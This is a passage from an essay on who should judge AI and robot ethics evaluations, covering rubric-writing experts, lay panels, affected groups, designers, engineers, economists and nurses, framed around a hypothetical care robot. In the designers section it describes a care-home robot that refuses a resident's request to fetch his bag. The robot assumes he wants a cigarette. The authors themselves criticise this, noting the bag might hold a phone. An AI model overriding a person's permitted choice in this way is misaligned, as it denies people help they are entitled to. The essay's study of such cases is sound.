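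About 64% of the experts had a doctorate, either a PhD or a law degree. The others had a bachelor's or master's degree and professional experience related to moral philosophy. More than half (55%) came from the United States, 17% from the United Kingdom and 11% from Canada. Two each came from India and Australia, and one each from Spain, Finland, Mexico, Korea and New Zealand. Nearly three-quarters were men. This is a larger and better-documented group than most evaluators can recruit, but it includes nobody from Africa or the Middle East. A rubric on what a daughter should know about her father's health might look different if experts from those regions had taken part.

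Each rubric has at least 20 criteria. Each criterion is supposed to cover one aspect of a response, and the expert weights it from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). The 1,000 rubrics contain 23,018 criteria. The largest group, 39%, covers whether the response identifies the relevant considerations, and only 8% cover avoiding illegal or harmful advice. For a separate set of 150 scenarios, experts wrote rubrics within one of five named theories. They had to know what a Kantian would say, for example, but did not have to judge whether the Kantian is right.

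Chiu and colleagues had a second expert review every rubric to reduce the influence of any one person's perspective. The reviewer could add or edit criteria before the research team checked the rubric. This should catch careless omissions and odd wording. It is less good at revealing disagreement, because a reviewer given a finished rubric will tend to improve it, even if they might have written a quite different one from scratch. Having two experts write separate rubrics for even 50 of the scenarios would show how much a rubric depends on who wrote it.

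Chiu and colleagues also wanted rubrics that reward good reasoning whichever conclusion it reaches. They tested this on 30 cases, each with two possible actions. Six experts wrote essays of about 500 words arguing for a randomly assigned conclusion, including one high-quality essay per case, and five other experts wrote high-quality essays arguing for the opposite conclusion. An automated scorer, which the researchers had compared with human graders, marked the essays against the rubrics. The two sets of high-quality essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.56).

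This is weaker evidence of neutrality than it appears. Even if every rubric had favoured one of the two conclusions, the averages would still have come out close together, because the researchers assigned the conclusions at random and each set of essays would have argued for the favoured side in about half of the cases. A more informative test would compare the two essays within each case, or check whether essays score higher when they reach the conclusion that the rubric's writer holds.

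Experts who were trying to write good essays scored well below the maximum of 1 on a rubric that other experts had written. Length probably explains part of this, since few people can fit more than 20 considerations into 500 words. But the low scores also suggest that an essay can be good without making many of the points on the rubric.

### When AI models write the rubrics

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, make a similar point about language models, whose benchmark scores had looked disappointing. The philosophers had written lists of considerations, while the models had written answers, which usually follow one line of argument and leave some considerations out. A low score therefore does not show that the model would have failed to list them.

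Zhu and Lazar therefore asked the models to do the philosophers' task and write rubrics for 100 of the cases. An automated scorer checked whether each point in the human rubric also appeared in the model's. The table shows the results, weighted by each point's importance, next to the same models' scores for ordinary answers.

| Model | Human rubric content captured by the model's rubric (%) | Score for an ordinary answer |
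|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The first three are frontier models, the most capable type, and the other four are small. Zhu and Lazar take the small models' results as further evidence that language models know the relevant moral considerations. Another explanation is that the test is easy. Llama 3.1 8B captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its ordinary answers scored 18 points lower. A long list of broad criteria will cover most of what a philosopher wrote, and padding doesn't lower the capture score. In another sample of 100 cases, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per case, compared with about 23 in the human rubrics.

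The figures also lack a human comparison. If a second philosopher's rubric captured 95% of the first one's, 89% would be good but slightly below human performance. If it captured only 60%, the models would be closer to each philosopher than the philosophers were to one another, which would be a reason to doubt using any single expert's rubric as the standard.

The philosophers and GPT-5.4 each left out points that the other included in their rubric. In one case, a journalist has to decide whether to write an anniversary feature about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosophers' rubric included the possibility that the other band members are blameless, and only GPT-5.4's included the journalist's lifelong love of the band as a possible source of bias.

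Zhu and Lazar compared human rubrics with those of 11 models on 100 cases, chosen because the human rubrics seemed to have the most points of their own. Adding up the comparisons for all 11 models, they counted 5,748 criteria that only the models had and 2,542 that only the humans had. Much of the models' surplus came from criteria about practical wisdom and framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or suggesting practical steps. On consequences, harms and benefits, the counts were almost equal, at 878 for the models and 917 for the humans.

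### Whether the experts broke their own rule

Under MoReBench's rubric-writing instructions, criteria should reflect what most good responses would include, not just one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 human criteria in the benchmark's 500 public cases against this rule. GPT-5.4 proposed rewrites for those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the rewrites. The process changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%.

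One criterion that failed required a response to explain that refusing medication would leave the user's therapist unsure how to proceed. A good response could easily leave that out. The rewritten version requires a response to explain what declining medication would mean in practice, including how it would affect treatment options. With the rewritten rubrics, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

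The 44% figure counts individual criteria, not whole rubrics, and it depends on the scorer. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three AI models that Zhu and Lazar compared on a sample of 100 cases. It failed 48% of the human criteria, while Kimi K2.5 failed 30%. All three models agreed on failing only 24%. GPT-5.4 also failed 31% of the criteria written by AI models, so they had trouble meeting its standard too. Still, all three scorers ranked the human rubrics last, behind those of 14 AI models, so one strict scorer is unlikely to explain the ranking.

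The result is easier to explain as a preference that AI models share. They may rate the phrasing of other AI models as more general because it resembles their own. No humans made these comparisons, but philosophers who had not worked on the benchmark could settle much of the question by rating a few hundred criteria without knowing who wrote them.

If they confirmed the finding, the human rubrics would be a poor checklist, because a response could lose marks for leaving out one philosopher's favourite argument. That would be a fault in how the experts carried out the task, not evidence that they misunderstood the cases. A specific criterion may even be an expert's most valuable contribution. For example, most people asked about the band would mention the victims and the journalist's career, but fewer would think of the drummer.

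General criteria also make it harder to tell models apart. The gap between the best and worst of the 13 models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6 after the rewrite. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, met 4,013 of the 4,581 rewritten criteria with positive weights, slightly more than the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. Either the small model reasons about these cases as well as the large one, or the rewritten criteria are too easy to meet.

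An evaluator can avoid some of this by having experts mark each criterion as either essential or a bonus. A response loses marks if it misses an essential point and gains marks if it makes a good but unusual one. The rubric can then reward the experts' insights without requiring them in every good answer.

### Philosophers' answers before lay judges

Lazar also worked on a less encouraging study of language models, in which Kilov and colleagues had models, lay people and philosophers answer moral cases. Members of the public then compared and judged the answers, including the philosophers'.

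In the first experiment, six models and a group of lay people responded to 12 published cases. For each case, the researchers used each model's first answer but picked the best lay answer, looking for substantive moral features and persuasive justifications. Then 590 people recruited online compared answers in pairs on the study's five dimensions. No model did significantly worse than the lay answers on any dimension, and several did better.

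In the second experiment, the researchers buried the relevant features of each case in irrelevant detail. They used 12 new cases and 586 new assessors, and added answers from professional philosophers, again choosing the best one for each case. Three of the six models fell significantly behind lay people at identifying what mattered. The largest change was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose chance of beating a lay answer on this dimension, as estimated by the study's statistical model, fell from about 53% to 41%.

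The reversal is real but moderate, and the new details may not be its only cause, because the cases, the lay writers and the assessors also changed between the experiments. Most assessors in the first experiment lived in the United States or Canada, while 73% in the second lived in the United Kingdom. Kilov and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026, but they tested older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

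The result for philosophers should hold up better over time. Kilov and colleagues had predicted that assessors would rate philosophers higher than lay people on moral skill, but they found no significant difference on any of the five dimensions. The philosophers did best at drawing clear overall conclusions, and even there a philosopher's answer had only an estimated 52% or so chance of beating a lay person's.

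This doesn't show that philosophical training is useless. The researchers chose from about five lay answers per case but only three from philosophers, so the lay answers were more likely to include an excellent one. The assessors were also lay people, who may not reward the distinctions that philosophers care about. For example, a careful answer on whether Martin's consent in March still counts could seem needlessly detailed to them.

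But an evaluator can't simply dismiss the assessors as unqualified. If philosophers judged the answers instead, they might well prefer other philosophers' work, since they share its vocabulary and habits. That preference could reflect better judgement or only familiarity. To learn more, an evaluator could have an editor even out the style of the answers, then ask both groups to rate them and explain their choices. If lay people changed their minds after reading the philosophers' explanations more often than philosophers did after reading lay people's, that would be some evidence that philosophical training had helped, though not conclusive, because philosophers are also trained to persuade.

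## The public and the people affected as judges

Lay people may deserve a place on a panel for three reasons, each of which calls for a different sample, even if philosophers reason better about ethics. They may know the norms of the place where the machine will work, they may have to live with what it does, or they may have a claim to a say in how machines treat people, regardless of what they know.

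If an evaluator wants to learn how local norms apply to the care robot's message to Ruth about her father's missed tablet, the judges should live in Martin's town or share his family's culture. They don't need to own a robot. A newcomer would be a poor choice, even one with excellent moral judgement.

If judges are chosen because they bear the consequences, they should be users and bystanders: older people who live with such robots, their relatives, the nurses who take the calls, and the friends whose visits the robot records. Bystanders are easy to miss because makers have lists of customers but not of visiting friends. Many of these judges have a stake in the answer. A daughter, for example, may sleep better if the robot tells her everything. The evaluator should still include her, because she is affected, but should report each group's ratings separately. Suppose eight of ten daughters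 approve of the message and only three of ten older people do. A panel with equal numbers of both would give 55% approval, while a panel of paying subscribers, who are mostly daughters, could give nearly 80%.

Citizens generally have a claim to a say, including those who will never meet a care robot, so the natural sample is a random one from the adult population. This claim doesn't depend on their judgments being right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* separates epistemic justification from political legitimacy. Roughly, the first concerns whether a machine's values are well supported, and the second whether the people subject to them have reason to accept how they came about. A citizens' panel mainly helps with legitimacy, since nine in ten citizens could approve of the message and still be wrong about what the robot owed Martin. The panel gives citizens a say only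 if their answer can change how the robot behaves, which it can't if the maker has already settled that.

### Deciding whose views count

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that evaluators who ask the public still have to take a moral position. He discusses machines that act on the combined ethical views of society, and points out that society has no single combined view. The result depends on whose views the designers include, which he calls standing, how they find out what those people think, and how they combine the answers.

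One of his examples is a self-driving car that can travel faster, which suits its occupants, or slower, which saves energy and suits almost everyone else. He cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. If the car learns how to drive from its occupants' choices, people outside the car have no standing, however carefully it measures and combines the occupants' wishes.

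Other groups are harder to include. About a quarter of the people alive are under 15, and elections leave them out. Parents can speak for them to some extent, but nobody can poll future generations or speak for them in the same way. An evaluator might want to exclude violent psychopaths, but someone then has to define who counts as one, and Baum notes that ideas about mental illness have changed dramatically over time.

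A panel can't decide who belongs on it by voting, because someone must first decide who takes part in that vote. Women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Baum also finds a tension between two common reasons for asking many people. One is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and the other is that crowds give better answers. An evaluator who calls the crowd's answers better needs a standard that doesn't come from the crowd, and so has to choose a moral view in advance. Someone who gives both reasons should decide beforehand which one takes priority if the crowd's answer looks wrong.

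Baum concludes that the case for building society's views into machines is weaker than it seems, and the case for giving them a fixed ethical view correspondingly stronger, though a fixed view raises many of the same questions. His argument has less force against panels. A car can drive at only one speed at a time, so its designers have to settle on a single answer, but an evaluator can publish the daughters' ratings beside the older people's and let readers see how much the choice of judges matters. Those ratings still leave out anyone who wasn't asked, such as the visiting friend.

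Public views can also change, and people with an interest in the score may try to change them. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers extreme ways of doing this, including using fertility policy to change who makes up society. A robot maker could try something much milder, such as running advertisements about lonely pensioners in the month before the panel meets.

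### Lay ratings of language models

Several studies have asked lay people to compare a language model's moral answers with a person's. For *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the US adult population on age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 299 people who finished the survey, 286 remained after attention checks.

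The participants read about five moral wrongs, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, they read two explanations of why it was or wasn't wrong, one by GPT-4 and one by an undergraduate. They chose between the two on ten qualities or said they had no preference. The researchers used GPT-4's first attempt each time, but picked the best student answers from those written by 68 people on an introductory philosophy course.

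Each choice for the machine counted as −1 and each choice for the student as +1, so a participant's total for each quality could range from −10 to +10. The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality and for agreement with the answer, and −1 for virtue, fairness, trustworthiness and being a better person. The answers did not differ significantly on compassion, emotion or bias.

Most participants leaned towards the machine, but the preference was small. The median score across all ten qualities was −1.4. A participant with that score who always expressed a preference would have chosen the machine about 5.7 times out of ten. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect (r = −0.64), but this statistic reflects how consistently participants leaned towards the machine, not how far each of them leaned.

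*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that participants were responding to style, and the test materials do not rule this out. Aharoni and colleagues had corrected the grammar and removed phrases such as "in my opinion", but GPT-4's answers were still about 25% longer on average. When participants later learned that a machine had written half of the answers, 70% said the two kinds differed in length, and the same share mentioned word choice.

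Garcia and colleagues give some reason to doubt that such features matter much by themselves. In their data, length, typing errors and pronouns seemed to affect agreement only by making people suspect a machine. Such suspicion can't explain much in the earlier study, where only seven of the 286 participants suspected a machine while rating. But typing errors and pronouns are crude measures of style, and a calm, well-organised answer might impress readers who suspect nothing.

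Undergraduates are also fairly easy to outperform. Danica Dillion and colleagues instead compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In an accompanying study, 501 US adults rated explanations by an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, slightly higher than those by other participants.

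GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which the researchers thought could explain part of its lead. It may also have been trained on some of the columns. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that its training data covers at least part of the period when the columns in the test were published.

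Their own study dealt with both problems. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release, and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style. The judges were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students, and 17 ethics experts from universities and the clergy. Some judges rated single pieces of advice on a seven-point scale, while others chose between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's.

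GPT-4's advice scored only 0.11 points higher on the scale, well within the margin of error, but it won 57% of the direct choices. An evaluator could therefore report a tie or a win for GPT-4, depending on the format used.

Lay people chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the MBA students 51.3%. Only the lay result was statistically significant. Only 11 experts made direct choices, so their result doesn't show that experts see through the machine's advice. The uncertainty around it runs from roughly 34% to 75%, which is compatible with a clear preference for either adviser. Lay people preferred GPT-4's advice despite an attempt to match the style, although one sample reply won't remove every difference.

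Meincke and colleagues then asked other participants, who had not yet read any advice, which adviser they would want, and 72.6% wanted a human. Among those who read both pieces of advice with the source marked, 53.2% did. A general opinion poll about care robots would probably measure how people react before they have seen what a robot does, so an evaluator should show lay judges what the robot did before asking them anything.

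### Perceived quality and correctness

All of these studies measure perceived quality. When participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more "accurate", they were reporting their impressions, and nobody compared the advice with a list of correct answers. In the robbery example from the study with students, both answers said the act was wrong. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, and GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's right to safety and autonomy. A judge who preferred GPT-4's answer must therefore have liked its explanation better.

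Perceived quality matters because advice that people find useless won't help them, and a family that distrusts its care robot will switch it off. Perceived quality is also some evidence of correctness if the judges understand the subject and can spot a bad argument.

An answer can read well and still be wrong. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which language models tended to favour inaction over action in moral dilemmas, and to answer "no" more often than "yes" even when the situation was logically identical. Suppose a model says no when one person asks whether the robot should tell Ruth about the tablet, and no again when another asks whether the robot should keep the matter from her. At least one answer is wrong. If each comes with a thoughtful paragraph, two panels that see only one question each could both give high ratings,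 and neither could notice the contradiction.

Recruiting more people reduces the errors that differ from judge to judge, as when one is in a bad mood and another misreads a sentence, because these tend to cancel out in the average. It doesn't remove an error that most judges share, such as a taste for confident prose. With 900 participants, the average would be very precise but would still include that error.

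Christian Terwiesch, who co-wrote the study involving MBA students, accepts that the quality of advice is hard to separate from its delivery. He told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*) that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* is also cautious. It compares GPT-4 to criminal psychopaths because both can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and GPT-4's high marks for rationality but not compassion fit the comparison.

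### Differences between publics

Most participants in these studies were American or recruited through one online platform, and other populations may judge differently. The Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, asked visitors to a website whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and found that preferences differed between clusters of countries.

The visitors had chosen to take part, which limits what the clusters show about whole countries. If people who enjoy logic puzzles are more likely both to play and to choose by the number of lives saved, a million more players will make the estimate more precise without making it more representative. The site might also have attracted mostly students in one country and a wider mix in another, in which case some of the difference between the two countries' results would reflect who visited.

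*DICES Dataset* (2023) instead collects many ratings of relatively few cases, from people whose demographics are known. It has over 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations with chatbots, given by a much smaller number of people. In one part of the dataset, 123 people rated 350 conversations each. Those 43,050 readings produced 731,850 ratings because each person gave 17 per conversation, including separate ones for problems such as bias. For the other part, *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) counts 119 raters, of whom 15 were Black and seven Indigenous or Pacific Islanders, so any conclusion from this part about what Indigenous people think of chatbots would depend on those seven people.

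The design does have a great advantage over a website that anyone can visit, because everyone in the smaller part rated the same conversations. A difference between groups therefore can't arise because one group happened to get nastier ones. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used these data to model each rater's safety labels with understandable concepts, such as whether the chatbot asked a follow-up question. It found that demographic groups differed systematically in their safety priorities, and that a majority vote would suppress some perspectives. With 123 raters, 62 make a majority, so 30 people could all object to a response without changing its final label.

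Broad groups can hide differences between their subgroups. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected ratings of AI-generated images from equal numbers of people in each combination of demographic traits. It used an index that is above 1 when members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. For Generation Z as a whole, the index was 1.03, so its members agreed with one another only slightly more than with outsiders. For Black members of Generation Z it was 1.38, and for white members 1.19. Women as a whole scored 1.04, while South Asian women scored 1.15.

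These differences are modest and concern offensive or harmful pictures rather than a robot's decisions, but they still matter for recruitment. If 20 members of a 100-person panel are young and 14 are Black, and the two traits are unrelated, about three members will be both. An evaluator who fills the age and ethnicity quotas separately could easily recruit no young Black members.

Even large sets of ratings can include very few people from some groups. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* compares eight sets of ratings, three of which list Middle Eastern raters separately. Only 21 of the 2,847 raters in those three sets are Middle Eastern, so the sets would be little help to someone who wanted to sell a care robot in Jordan.

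Differences between groups don't always reflect different values. *DICES Dataset* acknowledges that researchers need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from careless rating and badly designed questions. If older raters find an instruction confusing, their answers may look like a generational difference in ethics.

### OpenAI's public input exercise

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* reported a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on how the company's models should behave. It compared their answers with the Model Spec, the document that sets out the behavior OpenAI wants. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which leaves an average of fewer than 40 for each of the other countries. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

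Participants each saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible responses to each. Without reading the Model Spec, they ranked the responses, explained their rankings, scored ready-made criteria and wrote their own. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Spec.

The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI concluded that the public largely agrees with the Spec, but the figure is hard to interpret alone. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Knowing how often two participants agreed with each other would help, just as a human comparison would help with the rubrics that AI models wrote.

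The model is also a questionable stand-in for the Spec. OpenAI notes that the model had earlier been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the 80% may therefore reflect what the model had already learned about people's preferences.

The disagreements were more useful, and they clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to look for possible changes to the Spec. In the first, a model searched for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the public's. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked them against the participants' explanations. The automated method could handle far more responses, but only the researcher noticed that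 people wanted AI models to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and set others aside on principle or because they were not feasible. Its staff made these decisions in internal reviews, and changes to the highest-ranking rules were the least likely to succeed. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

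The survey is useful evidence of what a varied group of people prefer, and few developers have published as much about how they used such answers. It is weaker as a way of giving the public a say, because OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and kept the final decision. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply adopting the majority's preferences, since someone ranking responses to a single political prompt has no reason to consider what would happen if millions of people received similar responses. But the participants could have considered this if OpenAI had told them about the risk and given them time to discuss it. OpenAI says that future work needs more context and more time for deliberation.

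### Uninformed, impressionable and prejudiced judges

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects that lay judges don't think hard enough. He told Scientific American that it is "wrongheaded" to trust the average of crowd workers' casual judgements over an answer Appiah has thought about at length.

Some judges rush, though they aren't always the ones Marcus has in mind. Meincke and colleagues discarded responses given less than 20 seconds after the dilemma appeared. This removed 15% of the MBA students' responses but only 3% of those from lay people recruited online. The students were unpaid volunteers, while the lay people earned $15 each, so pay may affect how carefully people judge more than education does. Even so, 20 seconds is very little time to judge advice that took a philosopher days to produce.

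Lack of information is easier to fix than lack of effort. Lay people can read a page of background before they judge the message to Ruth. Whoever writes that page can steer them, as the writer of any case summary can. The evaluator could therefore ask both the robot's maker and a critic of care robots to check the page, and have a randomly chosen part of the panel judge without it to see how much the page changes the judgments.

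Discussion can give judges information that a briefing leaves out. A nurse on the panel may explain that families who get too many alerts start to ignore them, and a widower may describe what it was like when his children began to manage him. But confident speakers can sway the group towards their own opinion. If judges rate privately, discuss the case and then rate again, the evaluator can see whose ratings changed and ask why. A change that judges attribute to the nurse's point about alerts should count for more than one they can't explain.

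Informed judges can still be swayed by fluent writing. The evaluator can even out the style of the answers and also include a few polished ones with a serious flaw, such as overlooking Martin's explicit request for privacy. If the judges rate these as highly as sound answers, their other ratings mostly measure how well the answers are written.

A panel can also be well informed, careful and prejudiced. Suppose the robot tells Ruth that her father, Martin, has started seeing a man, and Martin lives in a town where most people disapprove of gay relationships. A panel of residents may well approve of the message. Their high score would accurately reflect local norms, even though the robot would have seriously wronged Martin.

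An evaluator who recruits more gay residents than their share of the population can report their views separately. If five of 100 randomly chosen residents are gay and all five object, approval falls by at most five points, and a reader could easily mistake their objections for noise. If the evaluator recruits 50 gay residents and 47 object, the pattern is too strong to be mistaken for noise. Adding those 50 to the main total would misstate the town's opinion, so the evaluator should report their ratings alongside it.

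Separate results show the conflict but do not resolve it, since minorities can be prejudiced too. An evaluator cannot just leave out the bigots either, because someone would have to decide who they are, the same problem Baum raises about psychopaths. It is more honest to set a few limits before the panel meets, such as forbidding the robot to disclose whom Martin is seeing, and to publish them with the score. The evaluator would then be taking a moral position openly, and readers who disagreed would know what to argue against.

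## Designers, engineers, economists and practitioners as judges

A philosopher or a daughter can rate the care robot's message about the missed tablet without knowing why the robot waited until eleven or what a district nurse would have done. People who build such machines or work beside them often know these things. But their work also tends to give them a stake in the machine, or a habit of looking at it in one way, and an evaluator who wants their knowledge has to account for that too.

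### Designers

A designer knows what the robot is for. Suppose it waits two hours before messaging Ruth because people in early trials often took their tablets late, and a quicker alert would have worried their families needlessly. A judge who doesn't know this may consider the delay negligent.

The designer chose the two hours, so an evaluator who asks her whether the robot acted well is partly asking her to judge her own decision. Even if she is honest, she may still picture the case as she did when she wrote the rule, imagining a forgetful man rather than a dizzy one.

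*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot for a care home where smoking is forbidden. Mohammed, a resident with respiratory problems and depression, asks it to help him relax and to fetch a bag from another room. When he turns down chewing gum and insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants a cigarette. It refuses and offers something else, such as meditation or a talk with a nurse. Paster and colleagues criticise their own design, noting that the bag might hold a phone and that Mohammed might prefer to smoke if the choice were his. They also note that their method leaves designers to decide when and how the robot should disobey.

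An outsider would probably have needed much longer to find those weak points. But the first test the designers propose is a simulation in which the robot reports only whether it will fetch the bag or refuse. They would measure its accuracy against "desired outcomes". If they also decide which outcomes are desired, a robot that kept a depressed man from his phone could pass the test.

Researchers also act as judges when they check their own benchmark. *RobotValues* (2026) tests household robots on situations where human values conflict, and uses AI models to check the quality of its scenarios and labels. To test these automated scorers, two of the benchmark's authors labelled a sample themselves and settled on one answer for each item. The scorers' results closely matched theirs. Many of the items were fairly factual, such as whether a household robot could perceive what the scenario required,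 so the authors' knowledge of the project helped. But their labels can't show whether an outsider would find the scenarios plausible, and the single agreed answer hides any initial disagreement between them.

### Engineers

An engineer knows what the machine could have done and how it tends to fail. The log may record that Martin left his tablet on the table when the camera showed only a small white object that could have been a mint. A judge who blames the robot for ignoring Martin when he said he was dizzy ought to know whether its microphone could have picked up the remark from the next room. Judges will also think of some alternatives that are beyond the machine. For example, asking Martin why he left the tablet is a better option only if the robot can understand his answer.

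This knowledge can make engineers too lenient. An engineer who knows how hard it is to recognise sarcasm may forgive a robot for taking "oh, tell the whole town" as consent, even though Martin still loses his privacy. Perhaps nobody should let a robot send messages if it can't tell consent from sarcasm. Engineers may also favour whatever they can count. Paster and colleagues suggest the time until a conversation reaches a resolution as one measure of how well a robot handles a refusal. They would also ask residents how satisfied they were, which helps because the time would also be short if a resident gave up quickly.

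The evidence on what engineers value is better. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed three groups. The first was 743 people who matched the US census on age, gender, race, region and income. The second was 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online such as labelling data. The third was 175 "AI practitioners", meaning people whose work relates to AI or machine learning, who are closer to the engineers here than to nurses. Removing everyone who failed more than one of four attention checks left 516, 607 and 140 people.

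Participants first picked the five most important values for AI systems from a list of 12. They then rated how important particular values were for four systems: one that predicts disease for a clinic, one that screens loan applicants for a bank, one that matches advertisements to viewers and one that recommends films. Finally, they said which value developers should put first when two conflicted.

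In the census-matched sample, 76% picked safety as one of their five values, and over 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. The AI practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

The practitioners also rated most of the values as somewhat less important than the public did. In Jakesch and colleagues' statistical model, the predicted rating for accountability in the banking case is 0.82 for a white man from the census-matched sample and 0.10 lower for a white man who is an AI practitioner. The two groups rated autonomy almost the same.

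Part of the difference came from who the practitioners were. Only 40% were women and 2.2% were Black, compared with 52% and 15% of the census-matched sample, and women and Black respondents tended to rate the values higher. Jakesch and colleagues attribute about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings to this. The practitioners were also twice as likely to call themselves liberal (52% against 26%), which accounts for about 27% of their different view of fairness. Most of the gap would therefore remain even with a more varied group of engineers. Familiarity with machine learning did not predict different ratings. It is hard to say how far the results extend to engineers in general, because 156 of the 175 practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter and the rest came from mailing lists at one large technology company.

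Nobody in this survey judged anything a machine had done. Someone who ranks privacy near the top of a list could still approve of the message to Ruth, and *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) notes that the survey reveals little about how participants reasoned. The survey is most relevant to writing the standard, where a group's priorities decide what goes in. A rubric written only by AI practitioners might include many questions about fairness and too few about safety for the public's taste.

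For some conflicts between values, it would hardly matter who wrote the rubric. All three samples put safety ahead of autonomy, and most people in each put privacy ahead of performance. But people were split on fairness versus performance, almost equally in the census-matched sample. The practitioners leaned further towards fairness, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for background and scenario. Martin's case mostly sets his safety against his autonomy and privacy, so this survey gives little reason to expect engineers and the public to disagree about it. Jakesch and colleagues warn that such agreement doesn't show that safety ought to come first.

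### Economists

Economists are trained to look for the indirect effects of a decision. If the robot reports every tablet that Martin leaves on the table, he may learn to flush them down the toilet, and Ruth will then know less than before. An economist is also likely to ask about the other ten thousand homes with the same robot, where each extra alert takes up some of a nurse's time. A judge who considers only Martin's case will tend to miss both effects.

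Economists usually weigh such effects by adding up gains and losses in people's welfare, which is itself a contested ethical standard. If the robot messages Ruth after Martin has withdrawn his consent, a welfare calculation counts only the effects of the breach, such as his distress or his loss of trust in the robot. An economist may also measure Martin's privacy by what he would pay to keep it, a method that assigns less value to the privacy of poor people because they can pay less.

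There is no direct evidence about economists as judges of machines. The nearest evidence compares their views on climate policy with those of philosophers. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, asked philosophers about the social discount rate and compared their answers with an earlier survey of economists. Governments use this rate to decide how much a future benefit is worth today. Small changes in it have large effects over long periods. A benefit of £1,000 in a hundred years is worth about £370 today at a rate of 1%, £138 at 2% and £20 at 4%.

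A rate of 2% had the most support in both disciplines. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, 91% of philosophers and 77% of economists were comfortable recommending it. The philosophers' figure comes from very few people, because the researchers found only 46 philosophers in the world with the relevant expertise. Of these, 29 replied, and almost half of those did not answer the question about the right level of the rate.

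The economists and philosophers differed more in their written remarks than in their numbers. *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate* (2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that economists mostly suggested technical improvements within a utilitarian framework that discounts the future. Philosophers pushed harder for other ethical approaches. One wanted a very low rate because of a duty not to harm future generations. Another thought people may, and sometimes must, give more weight to those close to them. Ben Groom, one of the study's economists, told the University of Exeter that the philosophers' perspectives complement the economists' and offer "ethical checks and balances".

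I would not infer from this that economists and philosophers would agree about a care robot, because the discount rate is a single number that both disciplines have argued over for decades. But the warning that matching scores can rest on different reasons still applies. An economist and a philosopher might each give the message to Ruth a 5 out of 7, the economist because the expected benefit outweighs the loss of privacy and the philosopher because Martin consented. If Martin withdraws his consent, the philosopher's score may drop to 2 while the economist's barely changes. An evaluator who had recorded only the original scores would not be able to predict this difference.

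### Nurses and other practitioners

Practitioners such as nurses and care workers know the setting. A nurse who visits people like Martin knows that some stop taking blood-pressure tablets because of dizziness, and that a relative who hears about it second-hand may simply tell them to take the tablets. She also works under a professional code with rules on matters such as confidentiality and consent, so unlike most judges, she has a standard that other people have already argued over and tested.

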